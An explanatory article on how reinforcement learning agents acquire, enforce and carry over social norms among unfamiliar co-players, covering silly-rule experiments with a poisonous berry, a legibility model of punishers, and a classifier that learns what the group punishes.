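# Norm-following and sanctioning agents among unfamiliar co-players in multi-agent reinforcement learning

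## What norms and sanctions are for learning agents

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several computer programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment, where each agent's results depend partly on what the others do. Groups of agents can come to follow rules because members punish those who break them. But an agent usually learns among the same few partners, and it may later meet co-players (other agents in the same environment) that it never met in training and that punish different things. Researchers who study norm-following among unfamiliar co-players examine what happens to the learned rules then. Their terms come from law, economics and philosophy as much as from computer science, and some, especially "norm", have a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech.

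Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, explain their model using drivers who honk at one another, and they mention that customs differ between cities. In an invented example, drivers in Northport honk at anyone who dawdles when the light turns green, but tolerate a car that rolls into a junction it cannot clear. Drivers in Southport wait patiently behind a dawdler and honk at anyone who blocks the junction. No sign states either rule. A driver who moves from Northport to Southport keeps the same car and finds much the same streets, but other drivers now honk at some of the newcomer's old habits.

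### Learning from reward

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent receives an observation, such as an image of the part of a game around it, picks an action, and gets a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that turns what it has observed and done so far into probabilities for its next action. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards over time. Designers often shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so the return becomes r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one.

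The standard model for several agents is the Markov game. It has a set of states, a set of actions and a reward function for each player, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state based on the current state and all players' actions. In most of the games that matter here, players see only part of the state and nobody tells them the rules. Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, put 24 agents into a game of this kind. Each had its own neural network and learned only from its own experience and reward. This setup gives an agent no reason to care about the group, so any rule-following must come from the rule's effect on the agent's own reward.

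### Norms, sanctions and conventions

In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast (2014) describe social norms as a community's evaluations of which acts deserve approval or disapproval. The evaluations are social because people expect any representative member of the community to share them. Hadfield and Weingast call the body that issues such evaluations in a legal system a classifier, borrowing the machine learning term for a function that sorts cases under labels, such as a spam filter.

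Classifying behaviour as permitted or forbidden does not by itself change how agents act, so the definition of a norm must also include enforcement. From here on, a norm is a group's classification of behaviour as permitted or forbidden, which members enforce through sanctions. A sanction is an act by one agent that lowers another agent's reward in response to that agent's behaviour. Compliance means avoiding what the group forbids. Enforcement means sanctioning agents that break the norm, whether or not the violation harmed the sanctioning agent.

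*What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2011) presents an earlier model that shows why the classification has to be common to the group. A seller deals with two buyers in every period and can save the cost of delivery by cheating one of them. There are no police or courts, so a buyer can punish the seller only by boycotting for one period. Suppose, for illustration, that the price is 10, the delivery cost is 6 and the discount factor is 0.9. Cheating one buyer saves the seller 6. If only one buyer boycotts, the seller loses one future profit of 4, worth 3.6 today, so cheating still pays. If both boycott, the loss is 7.2, which is enough to deter cheating. With the same price and discount factor, deterrence requires both buyers to boycott for any delivery cost between about 4.7 and 6.4.

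In Hadfield and Weingast's model, two buyers have private and differing opinions about what counts as a bad delivery. If each boycotts only over personal grievances, the seller faces one boycott at a time and keeps cheating. Punishment deters the seller only if both buyers respond to the same acts, so a buyer who got a good delivery must also join the boycott and give up a purchase. That buyer joins because everyone would take a failure to boycott as a sign that deterrence has ended. The model does not assume that buyers have a taste for punishing.

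Game designers have to choose which action agents can use to sanction each other. In the games of Vinitsky and colleagues, that action is firing a beam. One hit freezes the target for 25 steps and leaves a mark. Another hit while the mark lasts removes the target for 25 steps and deducts 10 points from its score. When an agent has another in range, firing counts as disapproval and holding fire counts as approval. This classification is crude, because agents also fire to drive rivals away from food. An observer who sees one hit can't tell which purpose it served, and has to look for a pattern across many hits.

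Other sanctions carry even less information. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) studies groups of language models that discuss exam questions. Members answer a rule-breaker only with "No response," so the offender loses the benefit of their reasoning and gets no hint about which rule it broke.

So far, this section has treated a sanction as something that lowers the target's reward. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* that this definition is incomplete. They model people on language models, and treat a sanction as information that makes the disapproved behaviour a less likely continuation in similar situations. On this account, a sanction affects everyone who sees or hears of it, whether or not it lowers their own reward. The reward-based definition is mostly enough for agents trained by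 reward, but the difference matters for language models, which can change their behaviour after reading about somebody else's punishment, without further training.

A convention is different from a norm, although the literature often uses the two words interchangeably. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes the philosopher David Lewis's 1969 account of convention as still arguably the received view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) illustrates it with two people who want to dine together at one of two restaurants. Each gets 1 if they meet and 0 if they do not, and neither cares which restaurant it is. Lewis calls a regularity a convention when everyone conforms to it, everyone expects the others to, all have roughly the same preferences, and each wants general conformity so long as nearly everyone else conforms. There must also be an alternative regularity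 that would have served the same purpose, and all of these conditions must be common knowledge.

Self-interest keeps drivers on the right even without sanctions, because a driver who switches to the left alone will crash. It gives less support to keeping junctions clear, because a driver who enters a blocked junction gets home sooner when everyone else holds back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) makes roughly this distinction: self-interest supports a convention once it exists, whereas obeying a social norm is almost never in the individual's immediate interest.

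The line between conventions and norms is not perfectly clear. Lewis thought that conventions tend to become norms, since people reproach those who depart from them. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert replied that this tendency is not enough to make enforcement part of what a convention is, which seems right for present purposes. A rough test for a convention is whether the behavior would last without punishment, as driving on the right would.

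### Free riders and slow starts

The game that Köster and colleagues built contains both of the problems that norms are supposed to solve. Agents walk around a field eating berries of several colours. Each agent gets 2 for a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other, and it can also replant berries in a colour of its choice. The more berries share a colour, the faster that colour ripens. Episodes start with an even mixture, so food is scarce. If everybody planted one colour there would be plenty for all, including those who would have preferred another. (Strictly, this breaks Lewis's clause about similar preferences. Köster and colleagues call the outcome a convention anyway, and the wider sense is the useful one here: one of several workable ways to coordinate, followed because the others follow it.)

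The free-rider problem arises because planting takes time away from eating, while the extra berries go to everyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a planter loses 3 points in missed meals each time it plants, and that each of the 24 agents, including the planter, gains 1. The group comes out 21 points ahead, but the planter ends up 2 points worse off. An agent that learns from its own reward will learn to let others plant. Punishment from the other agents can change this. If an idler loses 10 points whenever the punishment lands, and it lands one time in four, the idler loses 2.5 points on average. That is more than the 2 points it gains by not planting, so planting becomes the better choice. Deterrence depends on the size of the penalty multiplied by its likelihood, so lax enforcement can fail even when the penalty is harsh.

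The start-up problem would remain even in a group of tireless workers. If half of them plant red and half plant blue, they undo each other's work. Suppose that planting either colour gives a reward of 5 when most others plant the same and 1 when they do not, and that both colours are equally likely to become the majority. Each colour then has an expected reward of 3. If planting blue also brings an expected penalty of 1, its expected reward falls to 2 and agents drift towards red. Each agent that switches makes red more attractive to the rest. A small penalty is enough because agents have no private gain from choosing blue over red that it would need to outweigh.

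Vinitsky and colleagues describe the motives for not contributing as fear early in learning, when too few others contribute, and greed later, when enough do. They add that norms can help by changing the payoffs and, at the same time, selecting among outcomes that are already stable. Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira argue in *A Theory of the Critical Mass* that cooperation in human groups sometimes also starts when a few unusually committed members make the first contributions and draw in the rest.

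When strangers arrive, it matters whether a norm depends on punishment. The worked numbers suggest that the choice of colour can outlive its enforcers, because once everyone plants red, a lone blue planter does badly even without punishment. The rule against idling needs continued enforcement, since agents are tempted to idle again as soon as the penalties stop.

All this assumes that some agents will punish others. Aiming a beam at an idler also takes time and benefits the whole group, so agents can free-ride on punishment too. One proposal is that agents learn to punish with the help of silly rules, which are enforced rules whose content has no direct effect on anyone's welfare.

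### New co-players make a new environment

From any one agent's position, the other agents are part of the world. Take a game with two players and write T(s′ | s, a, b) for the probability of reaching state s′ from state s when the agent does a and its co-player does b. If the co-player picks b with probability π(b | s), the agent in effect lives in a world where

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b).

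T includes the map, the physics and the growth of berries. Replacing the co-player changes π, and therefore both P and the agent's expected reward, while T stays the same. For example, rolling into a full junction saves the driver half a minute in both Northport and Southport, but in Southport other drivers honk.

Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) point out in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* that a policy that worked well against one set of co-players can become useless against another. Their test suite therefore keeps the physical game familiar but fills some of the places with agents that the tested agents have never met.

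The agent could adjust with more training, but slowly. Köster and colleagues compare this kind of learning to habit: the learner stores estimates of how much reward its actions have brought and revises them gradually, so it needs many repetitions to adapt to a change in circumstances, while a planner could switch at once. Melting Pot tests agents zero-shot, meaning without further training, so an agent can adapt only as far as its existing policy responds to what it observes. It might stop planting red after seeing red planters punished, but if every partner in training punished the same thing, it had little opportunity to learn such a response. Tests that pair agents from separate training runs (cross-play) show that unfamiliar partners can cause problems even where nobody punishes anything.

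### Four things that "the norm survives" can mean

When an agent trained in one group joins another, the claim that "the norm survived" could mean several things. The agent may still avoid what its first group forbade, or it may have adopted the local norm and avoid what the new group forbids. It may enforce the local norm correctly, sanctioning what the new group forbids and nothing else. Or it may merely continue to earn a good return.

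Four drivers who have moved from Northport to Southport show that an agent can follow the local norm, enforce it or earn a high return without doing the others. Ana still follows Northport's norm. She sets off the moment the light changes, honks at drivers who are slow to start, and enters full junctions. She ignores the local norm and punishes the wrong people, but her return is excellent because horns hardly bother her and she crosses town faster than anyone. Ben has learned to keep junctions clear but never honks, so he complies with the local norm without enforcing it. Carla honks at everyone who blocks a junction but blocks junctions herself. Dev is so anxious about horns that he stops short of every junction, even empty ones, so he has never broken the local norm but is always late.

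Enforcement also deserves its own column because societies differ in their rules about how to punish, which *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* calls metanorms. A newcomer can therefore pick the right offender and still respond in the wrong way. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* suggests that much human enforcement is very simple: people find unfamiliar behaviour unpleasant and are less friendly to whoever produces it. If that is right, a newcomer will begin by punishing, out of habit, whatever looked odd at home.

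Researchers' scoring methods have the same gaps. Melting Pot's main measure is the average return of the agents under test, which would make Ana look better than she is. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests newcomers, agents that enter an established group without knowing its norm and are physically able to break it. The newcomer's reward at each step is its task reward, minus a fixed penalty λ if its move broke the norm. When λ is small compared with the gain from a shortcut, breaking the norm gives the higher return. An agent that stands still, on the other hand, may break no rule and achieve nothing. Li and colleagues therefore report a joint score, which counts an episode as a success only if the newcomer reaches both of its goals without breaking the norm, and they arrange the episodes so that the shortest route always breaks it. Ana and Dev would both fail. Ben would pass,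 but so would a driver who honked at the wrong people, because newcomers in NormGym can only move or wait, so the score can't measure whether they sanction correctly.

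## How arbitrary rules help agents learn to punish and comply

A reinforcement learning agent starts out acting at random, so it has to learn both to follow rules and to enforce them. In one set of simulations, groups of agents learned both skills faster when one of their rules served no purpose.

Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield introduced the term "silly rule" in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018). They call a rule important if one agent's compliance directly benefits another agent, as with a speed limit. Silly rules, such as dress codes, bring no such benefit, but people who live by them may care about them a great deal. Awá men, hunter-gatherers in Brazil, for example, spend four or more hours a day making and mending arrows, which they keep warm in smoke and fit only with dark feathers. On nine foraging trips in one season, they carried 402 arrows and used nine, and they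 shot most of their game with a shotgun. When one man made his arrows far too long and gave them bright feathers, the others mocked him.

The mockery shows that the arrow style is a norm and not just a habit. Newcomers built on language models have trouble with this distinction. Wynn and colleagues found that these agents copied other members' personal quirks along with the enforced rule, even when the copying put them at a disadvantage.

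A group may keep rules that take up time and do no direct good because following them is an easy way to show membership. Another possible reason is that people can't tell which of their inherited practices matter, so they keep them all. For example, many cultures that depend on maize soak it in an alkaline solution, often without the cooks knowing that this prevents long-term harm to health. Leibo and colleagues add that the processes that create and sustain norms put few limits on what the norms require. These accounts explain how silly rules can survive, but they give no reason to expect that a group would be better off with them.

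### The poisonous berry

The main evidence for a benefit comes from *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, January 2022). It uses a different game from the replanting study, which Köster also led. Eight agents, drawn from a population of twelve with separate neural networks, forage for 1,000 steps in a small two-dimensional world. Each agent sees only a square window of pixels around itself. Berries come in 24 colours, are worth 4 points each, and grow back so quickly that agents don't have to compete for them.

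Berries of one colour are poisonous. Eating one has no effect for 100 steps, but after that the agent gets 1 point instead of 4 for each berry it eats. No agent can see any symptom. This creates a credit assignment problem, because the agent has to learn which of its past actions reduced its reward. By the time the loss arrives, it has eaten plenty of other berries and met other agents. Two details of the training probably make this harder. With the discount factor of 0.99, a loss 100 steps away counts for only about 37% of an immediate one. The networks also learn from stretches of 100 steps at a time, so a poisonous berry and its first ill effect do not fall within the same stretch.

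Köster and colleagues compared three versions of the game:

- With no rules, agents can eat anything.
- With the important rule, the poisonous berry is taboo. An agent that eats one becomes marked, which means that it changes colour in the eyes of the other agents. It cannot see its own mark.
- With the silly rule added, the poisonous berry is still taboo, and so is one harmless berry. Eating either produces the same mark.

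The researchers trained 15 populations under each of the two sets of rules and five without rules. In every version, all agents can fire a punishing beam at a nearby agent. Hitting a marked agent removes the mark and earns the punisher a reward.

| Target of the beam | Punisher | Target | Group as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked agent | +15 | −35 | −20 |
| Unmarked agent | −20 | −35 | −55 |

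The taboo on the poisonous berry only loosely fits Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' definition of an important rule, which requires that compliance benefit somebody else. This berry harms the agent that eats it, so an agent that understood the poison would avoid it without any rule. The problem in this game is ignorance, so the results do not show that silly rules would help against free riders who understand their own interests, such as the idlers in the replanting game.

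### When punishing pays

Suppose an agent has another in its sights and thinks the target is marked with probability p. Firing brings an expected reward of

15p − 20(1 − p) = 35p − 20,

which is positive only if p is above 4/7, or about 57%. An agent that cannot yet recognise marks loses points on its shots unless more than four in seven of its targets happen to be marked. It first has to learn what a mark looks like.

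The agent also has to punish quickly, because time spent chasing an offender is time away from food. If it misses two berries during a chase, or 8 points, the probability that the target is marked must rise to 80% for firing to be worthwhile. If it misses four berries, or 16 points, punishing isn't worthwhile even when the target is certainly marked. Agents therefore need practice at spotting, reaching and hitting marked agents, and they can only practise when there are marked agents around. A second taboo doubles the number of berry colours that produce marks.

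An agent that might eat a taboo berry faces a more one-sided choice, since it gains 4 points from the berry but loses 35 if punished. A harmless taboo berry therefore stops being worth eating once the chance of punishment exceeds 4/35, or about 11%. Even fairly inconsistent enforcement is enough to deter an agent that has connected the punishment with the berry. That connection is easier to learn when punishment is reliable and when it comes quickly, because the agent has then done less in between.

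Every punishment lowers the group's total, even a correct one, and a rule against harmless meals produces extra punishments. A correct punishment takes 20 points from the group, while a poisoned agent loses 3 points on every berry. Preventing one poisoning therefore makes up for a correct punishment if the agent would have eaten at least seven berries while poisoned. Whether punishment raises the group's total overall depends on how many poisonings it prevents. Köster and colleagues measured the group's return after subtracting all the points lost to punishment, and found that after the early stages of learning, groups with either set of rules earned more than groups with none.

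Köster and colleagues set the reward for a correct hit at 15 points, which they call hefty. This removes the temptation to leave punishing to others. Their experiment shows how agents learn to punish when punishing is rewarded, but it doesn't explain where the reward would come from. They do conjecture that if agents were also marked for ignoring an offence, others would learn to punish that too.

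### Punishment comes before compliance

Without rules, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. The time they spent poisoned did not fall at any point in training.

With rules, agents learned in a fairly clear order. They first cut down on shots at unmarked agents, which lost points for both sides. Hits on marked agents then rose steeply, as agents got better at recognising and catching offenders. Later those hits declined, and agents ate fewer taboo berries. The drop in taboo berries shows that agents had started to obey. The time they spent marked doesn't show this on its own, because it fell throughout and could have fallen only because punishers were removing marks faster. Agents had little reason to obey earlier, because eating a taboo berry carries little penalty until somebody in the group can punish competently.

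The silly rule sped up this sequence. Early on, agents in populations with the rule ate more taboo berries and punished one another more, as one would expect with two forbidden colours instead of one. Their violations then fell faster and to a lower level, so that by the later stages they ate fewer taboo berries in total than the populations with a single taboo.

Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods of about 100 million steps each and compared the group's return in each period. Populations with the silly rule earned more in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods (p = 0.0005, 0.003 and 0.022), between about 300 and 600 million steps into training. After correction for the higher chance of a false positive across ten comparisons, only the differences in the fourth and fifth periods remain significant.

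The silly rule gives the group a head start but no lasting increase in wealth. By the end, agents in both kinds of population know how to punish and what to avoid, so extra practice helps little. The silly rule still has a drawback, because agents pass up a good berry and sometimes punish one another over it. A head start would help more in a group that never finishes learning, for example because new members keep arriving or the important rules keep changing. The experiment does not test this inference, because membership and rules stayed fixed throughout each run.

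Some benefits of the silly rule did last. In the first version of the work, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) report that the rule consistently reduced poisoning, even when it did not raise the group's return. They suggest that some agents may have avoided poison in wasteful ways, such as moving more slowly in general. Some populations with only the important rule learned to punish accurately but then relapsed into hitting large numbers of unmarked agents, while populations with the silly rule did not relapse. This stability matters because every mistaken hit loses 55 points. However, Köster and colleagues could not say what caused the relapses, and such instability is common in deep reinforcement learning.

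Köster and colleagues also tested this explanation in the 2020 version. If silly rules help by giving agents practice, they should help more in crowded worlds, where agents see more offences and have less far to go to punish them. They should also help more when the poison is harder to detect unaided. The researchers varied the number of players from six to ten, the number of berry colours from 16 to 28, and the delay before the poison acts from 50 to 150 steps. Each change significantly altered the size of the benefit, which tended to grow as predicted, though not smoothly. It was largest with eight players, the standard setting, and smaller with nine or ten. The degrees of freedom in the tests imply an average of only about seven populations for each combination of rule and setting, so some of the unevenness may be noise. These results are decent support for the practice account, but weaker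 evidence than the main comparison.

### Does early punishment cause later obedience?

Populations trained under the same rules still differed, and Köster and colleagues used those differences to test their account. For each population, they measured how much the agents punished during the first fifth of training and how long they spent poisoned during the second fifth. With only the important rule, the correlation was −0.79, so populations that punished more early on spent much less time poisoned later. With the silly rule added, it was −0.39, which could easily be chance with 15 populations (p = 0.15). The populations with the silly rule all punished a lot and spent little time poisoned, so there was less variation to correlate.

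Agents in a group constantly react to each other, which makes such correlations hard to interpret. To see what individual agents had learned, Köster and colleagues copied each agent at 20 points during training and placed each copy in a small room that was empty except for either a berry or a marked player. Each copy had 30 steps to eat the berry or fire at the player, and it did not learn during the test.

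Agents trained with either set of rules avoided the poisonous berry, and those trained with the silly rule also avoided the harmless taboo berry. The silly-rule agents learned to avoid the poison sooner than agents with only the important rule and were more ready to punish the marked player. Early readiness to punish was again correlated with eating less poison later, at −0.86 for the important rule alone and −0.46 (p = 0.085) with the silly rule added.

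The rooms remove one difficulty, since nobody else is present to influence the agent, but they don't establish whether learning one skill helps agents learn the other. A population that happened to learn quickly would become good at punishing early and good at avoiding poison soon afterwards, even if neither skill helped with the other. The experimental comparison is better evidence for a causal link, because Köster and colleagues added a taboo, changed nothing else, and saw more punishment followed by less poisoning. The rooms also never contained an unmarked player, so only the counts of mistaken hits in the full game can show whether an agent fires at offenders or at anyone it meets.

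In the empty rooms, the agents avoided taboo berries even though nobody was there to punish them. Their compliance had become a habit tied to the berry's colour and did not depend on seeing an enforcer. Such agents would probably keep following their old taboos in any new group, at least until further training changed them.

### Which skill carries over to another norm

Köster and colleagues explain the benefit of silly rules by noting that enforcement skills transfer between rules more easily than compliance skills. An agent that has learned to chase and hit marked offenders can do so whatever the offence was. To comply with a taboo, however, an agent has to recognise the forbidden berry before eating it, and knowing that pink berries are forbidden doesn't help it avoid teal ones. Practice on a silly rule therefore improves enforcement of every rule, which makes it easier for agents to learn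 to comply with each one.

This fits the results, but much of the effect comes from the game's design. The environment detects violations and changes the offender's colour. Both taboos produce the same mark, and hitting a marked agent earns 15 points whichever taboo it broke. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that the two rules look identical to an agent that has not learned about the poison. A punisher only has to fire at agents of a certain colour, and can do so without knowing what the taboos are or even that they exist.

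Some human societies have worked roughly like this. In medieval Iceland, as Köster and colleagues point out, a "law speaker" could publicly label acts as unlawful and citizen juries declared people outlaws, but ordinary citizens did the enforcing. A foreigner who could recognise a declared outlaw could join in the shunning without studying the law. In most groups, though, offenders are not marked. A would-be punisher has to judge whether an act was an offence, and that judgement is as specific to each norm as compliance is. The asymmetry is convincing for chasing and aiming but not for knowing whom to chase, which is why other researchers have built agents that learn what their group punishes from the sanctions they observe.

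Nobody tested the claim by moving agents between groups. Each population of twelve agents trained under one set of rules, and all eight players in an episode came from the same population. The rest of this passage is therefore inference about what the claim implies. Suppose an agent trains in a population that forbids the poisonous berry and teal berries, then moves without further training into one that forbids the poisonous berry and yellow berries. Teal and yellow berries are both harmless, and the marks look the same in both populations.

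The newcomer will probably punish correctly from the first step, because the environment marks yellow-eaters and the newcomer fires at marked agents. It will probably also keep avoiding teal, which reduces its reward very little when food is plentiful. But it will probably eat yellow berries. The other agents will punish it for this, but it never learned to respond to punishment by giving up the colour it had just eaten, because the taboos in its old population never changed.

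In an invented example, the newcomer eats one berry of each of the 22 colours it does not avoid, and the residents punish it half the time it eats a yellow one. The residents eat the same number of berries, also of 22 colours, and earn 88 points. The newcomer loses an average of 17.5 points to punishment and ends up with 70.5, about a fifth less. It enforces the local norm perfectly but still follows its old norm instead of the local one.

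If the marks are removed and residents instead punish agents they have seen eating yellow, the newcomer still avoids teal and eats yellow, but it no longer punishes anyone, even agents that eat teal. It had learned to avoid eating teal itself and, separately, to shoot at agents that had changed colour, but not that eating teal is an offence in others. A human moving to a new country would probably keep both obeying the old rule and enforcing it, whereas this agent would only keep obeying it.

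### People who watch others punish

Humans may also have a general skill at enforcing norms that they apply to offences they have not seen anyone punish. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* (2026) reports an online experiment on this with 314 adults in Quebec. Participants read 17 short scenes in which somebody breaks a social norm, such as swearing at their children's daycare. They rated how inappropriate each behaviour was, then said whether they would do nothing, gossip about the person, avoid them in future or make a derogatory remark.

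Next they read 22 new scenes, guessed how another participant had reacted to each one, and saw the real answer. The experimenters had selected these answers so that 15 of the 22 showed the same kind of punishment, which was gossip for some participants, avoidance for others, and confrontation for the rest. Finally, everyone responded to the original 17 scenes again. Because these differed from the 22 scenes, participants could not just copy someone's reaction to a particular offence.

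People shifted towards the punishment they had seen. Among those who had watched others gossip, the estimated probability of choosing gossip rose from 2.6% to 6.0%, while in the other two groups it rose by about one percentage point. The estimates for the other punishments rose less, from 1.2% to 2.7% for avoidance and from 1.0% to 1.6% for confrontation, among people who had seen that punishment. Each of these two increases was significantly larger than the increase in one comparison group but not the other. The effects are small, and doing nothing was the most common response at the start, at 73%.

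The participants became more willing to punish the offences, but on the whole their ratings of how bad the offences were hardly changed. Ratings did rise slightly among people who switched from doing nothing to punishing. This fits the idea that enforcement is partly separate from judgements about what is wrong, and that a way of enforcing can spread from one norm to others.

The comparison with the berry game is limited. The participants already knew which behaviours their society frowns on, so they started with the equivalent of the game's marks. They only said what they would do, and their answers had no consequences for them. Everyone watched a fairly punitive set of people, so the experiment can't rule out that the general increase in punishing came from answering the same questions twice. The game also can't represent metanorms, the rules about how to punish, because Köster's agents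 have a single sanction, the beam, which is appropriate for every offence in every population.

### Silly rules as evidence about the group

Besides providing practice, silly rules may help by showing a group's members whether others will enforce its rules. Members need to know this before they rely on the rules, and waiting for a serious offence to find out is risky. Breaches of a dress code happen more often and do no harm, so members can learn from how others react to them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make this argument and call the effect legibility.

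In their model, some group members are punishers, who punish every violation they witness, and the rest never punish. Everyone knows the rules, but nobody knows θ, the share of punishers. In each round, each member either stays in the group or leaves for a safe payoff of 0. Those who stay meet in pairs, and a randomly chosen important or silly rule applies to each meeting. Punishers give up a small payoff c to signal that they are punishers. One of the pair becomes the potential victim and the other the bystander. An outsider then obeys the rule if the bystander is a punisher and breaks it otherwise. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 when the outsider obeys it and loses 1 when the outsider breaks it. If the rule is silly, the victim gets 0 either way.

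Leaving aside the signalling cost, membership is worthwhile only if more than half of the members are punishers. Each member estimates the proportion of punishers, θ, as α/(α + β). The starting values of α and β work like past sightings of punishers and non-punishers, and the member adds one to the relevant number after each meeting. A member of a long-established group might start with 30 and 20, which gives an estimate of 0.6, and it would take eleven non-punishers in a row to bring that below one half. A member whose confidence has been shaken might start with 1.2 and 0.8, which also gives 0.6, but a single non-punisher would lower the estimate to 0.4. Anyone who leaves stops receiving new evidence and so never has a reason to come back.

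The density d is the proportion of meetings that silly rules govern. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that silly meetings come on top of important ones and do not replace them. With a density of 0.9, members have ten meetings in the time that would otherwise contain one, and on average one of the ten is important. To keep the value of the important meetings the same, they adjust the discount factor γ to

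γ_d = 1 − (1 − d)(1 − γ).

For example, if γ and d are both 0.9, the adjusted factor is 0.99. Each meeting takes a tenth as long, so members discount less from one meeting to the next.

If signalling is free, more silly rules are always better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that as the density d of silly rules approaches 1, a member's loss from not knowing θ at the start falls to zero. In the proof, a member watches 1/√(1 − d) meetings and then decides permanently whether to stay. At a density of 0.99, that is 10 meetings, of which an expected 0.1 are important. At 0.9999, it is 100 meetings, of which an expected 0.01 are important. The member therefore sees more behaviour at less risk as density rises, and in the limit makes the same choice as someone who knew θ from the start.

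But signalling has a cost, so they also simulated groups of 100 agents with different costs and densities of silly rules, running 1,000 groups for each setting. When 60% of members were punishers and everyone was already confident of this, silly rules did only harm. At a cost of 0.02 per signal, groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly, while those with the fewest kept their members. A member is the victim in half of the important meetings and gains an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 when it is, so each important meeting is worth 0.1 to it. At a density of 0.9, a punisher sends ten signals for each important meeting and loses 0.2, so it does better to leave. Punishers break even at a density of 0.8, or four silly meetings for every important one.

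The results changed when members were unsure of one another. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues kept the share of punishers at 60% but gave everyone the low-confidence starting values of 1.2 and 0.8, as might happen after a rumour that nobody enforced the rules any more. When signals reduced members' payoffs only slightly, about three quarters of the groups with a silly-rule density of 0.9 survived for 250 units of time (each unit containing one important meeting on average), and the survivors averaged 50 members. Groups with fewer silly rules did worse, and those that survived lost most of their members before stabilising. In a group with many silly rules, a member could keep watching the others at little risk, because most of the interactions it saw put nothing at stake.

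Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then made the rumour true by lowering the share of punishers to 40%, so that members lost out by staying in the group. Groups with many silly rules now collapsed within a few units of time, while groups with fewer lasted longer. The researchers count the rapid collapse as a success because members were better off leaving, but this is true only because the model gives them somewhere safe to go.

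The benefit therefore requires that members be uncertain about each other and that silly rules take little time and effort to follow. The second condition is hard to meet. Four hours a day is a lot of time to spend on arrows as a signal, and the model probably doesn't explain the Awá's arrows by itself, although they illustrate the kind of rule it describes. The model also makes the favorable assumption that silly meetings never displace important ones.

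Both the model and the berry game also assume that agents enforce all rules alike. A punisher in the model punishes violations of every rule, so someone who objects to the wrong hat will also object to theft. In the berry game, breaking either taboo leaves the same mark, and punishing either violation earns the same reward. In a group that policed clothing strictly but ignored theft, a member who saw others punish the wrong hat would wrongly expect them to punish theft too.

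An agent that joins a group of strangers is in much the same position as the model's member with uncertain beliefs, and it can learn a lot about the group by watching how residents treat trivial offences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ask what happens when the newcomers are machines. If many artificial agents, such as self-driving cars among human drivers, ignored silly rules, people might have less evidence about whether anyone still upholds the important ones.

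They expect silly rules to vary more from group to group than important rules, because silly rules can change without the kind of reason that usually lies behind a change in an important one. A newcomer could therefore reasonably guess that its new group forbids theft, but not what the dress code is. Li and colleagues made all 50 norms in NormGym arbitrary so that newcomers would have to learn them through interaction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model does not cover that kind of learning, because its group members know from the start what counts as an offence, though they can learn whether the others punish.

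## Agents that learn what their group punishes

In the poisonous-berry game, the environment marked offenders for the agents. In work released in 2021 and published in *Collective Intelligence* in 2023, Vinitsky and colleagues removed most of that help. Their agent, the Classifier Norm Model (CNM), has no norm chosen for it in advance. It learns from records of past punishments to predict what its group will punish, and it earns a small extra reward for punishing the same things.

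### From a record of punishments to a norm

Vinitsky and colleagues build their model on sanctioning opportunities, which are moments when one agent could punish another. In their games, an agent has this opportunity when another agent is in range of its beam, which reaches three squares ahead, and the beam has recharged since its last use. Each opportunity adds an entry to a record, containing the context c (what the potential punisher saw just before it acted) and a label z (1 if it fired, 0 if it did not).

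In the main experiments, every agent receives the whole public record, including entries about agents it has never met. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to gossip, or to a database to which every car uploads its dash-cam footage of honking.

The context here is a single image, though it could include everything the punisher has seen and done. One image is enough because agents carry visible traces of their recent behaviour. Vinitsky and colleagues give the example of a child who has stolen a cookie and still has chocolate on its face, so an adult can disapprove without having seen the theft.

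Each agent has its own classifier Ψ, a neural network that takes a context c and gives the probability that the agent in view will be punished. Training adjusts the classifier to reduce the cross-entropy loss over the M entries in the record:

L = −(1/M) Σ [ z log Ψ(c) + (1 − z) log(1 − Ψ(c)) ].

Only one of the two terms contributes to the sum for each entry. When the classifier gave a 0.9 probability of punishment, the entry adds about 0.11 if the punisher fired and about 2.3 if it did not, so confident mistakes increase the sum greatly.

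Agents punish far less often than they refrain from punishing, so a classifier trained on the raw data could do quite well by always predicting no punishment. Vinitsky and colleagues therefore sample 32 punishments and 1,024 non-punishments from each batch and average the loss over each set separately, which gives the two sets equal weight.

With equal weights, the best prediction is above 0.5 whenever agents punish a behaviour more often than average, even if they rarely punish it. Suppose that agents fire at 3% of the blue planters they could hit and 1% of the red planters, and that both kinds of planter are equally common. A classifier trained on the raw record would output 0.03 for blue and 0.01 for red, so neither behaviour would count as an offence. The reweighted classifier would output about 0.60 for blue and 0.33 for red, so planting blue would count as an offence.

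The agent's reward at each step is its reward from the game plus an extra term Ω:

- Ω = +α if it punishes and Ψ(c) is at least 0.5,
- Ω = −β if it punishes and Ψ(c) is below 0.5,
- Ω = 0 if it does not punish.

The policy also receives the classifier's yes-or-no prediction as an input, so the agent can take it into account before deciding whether to fire.

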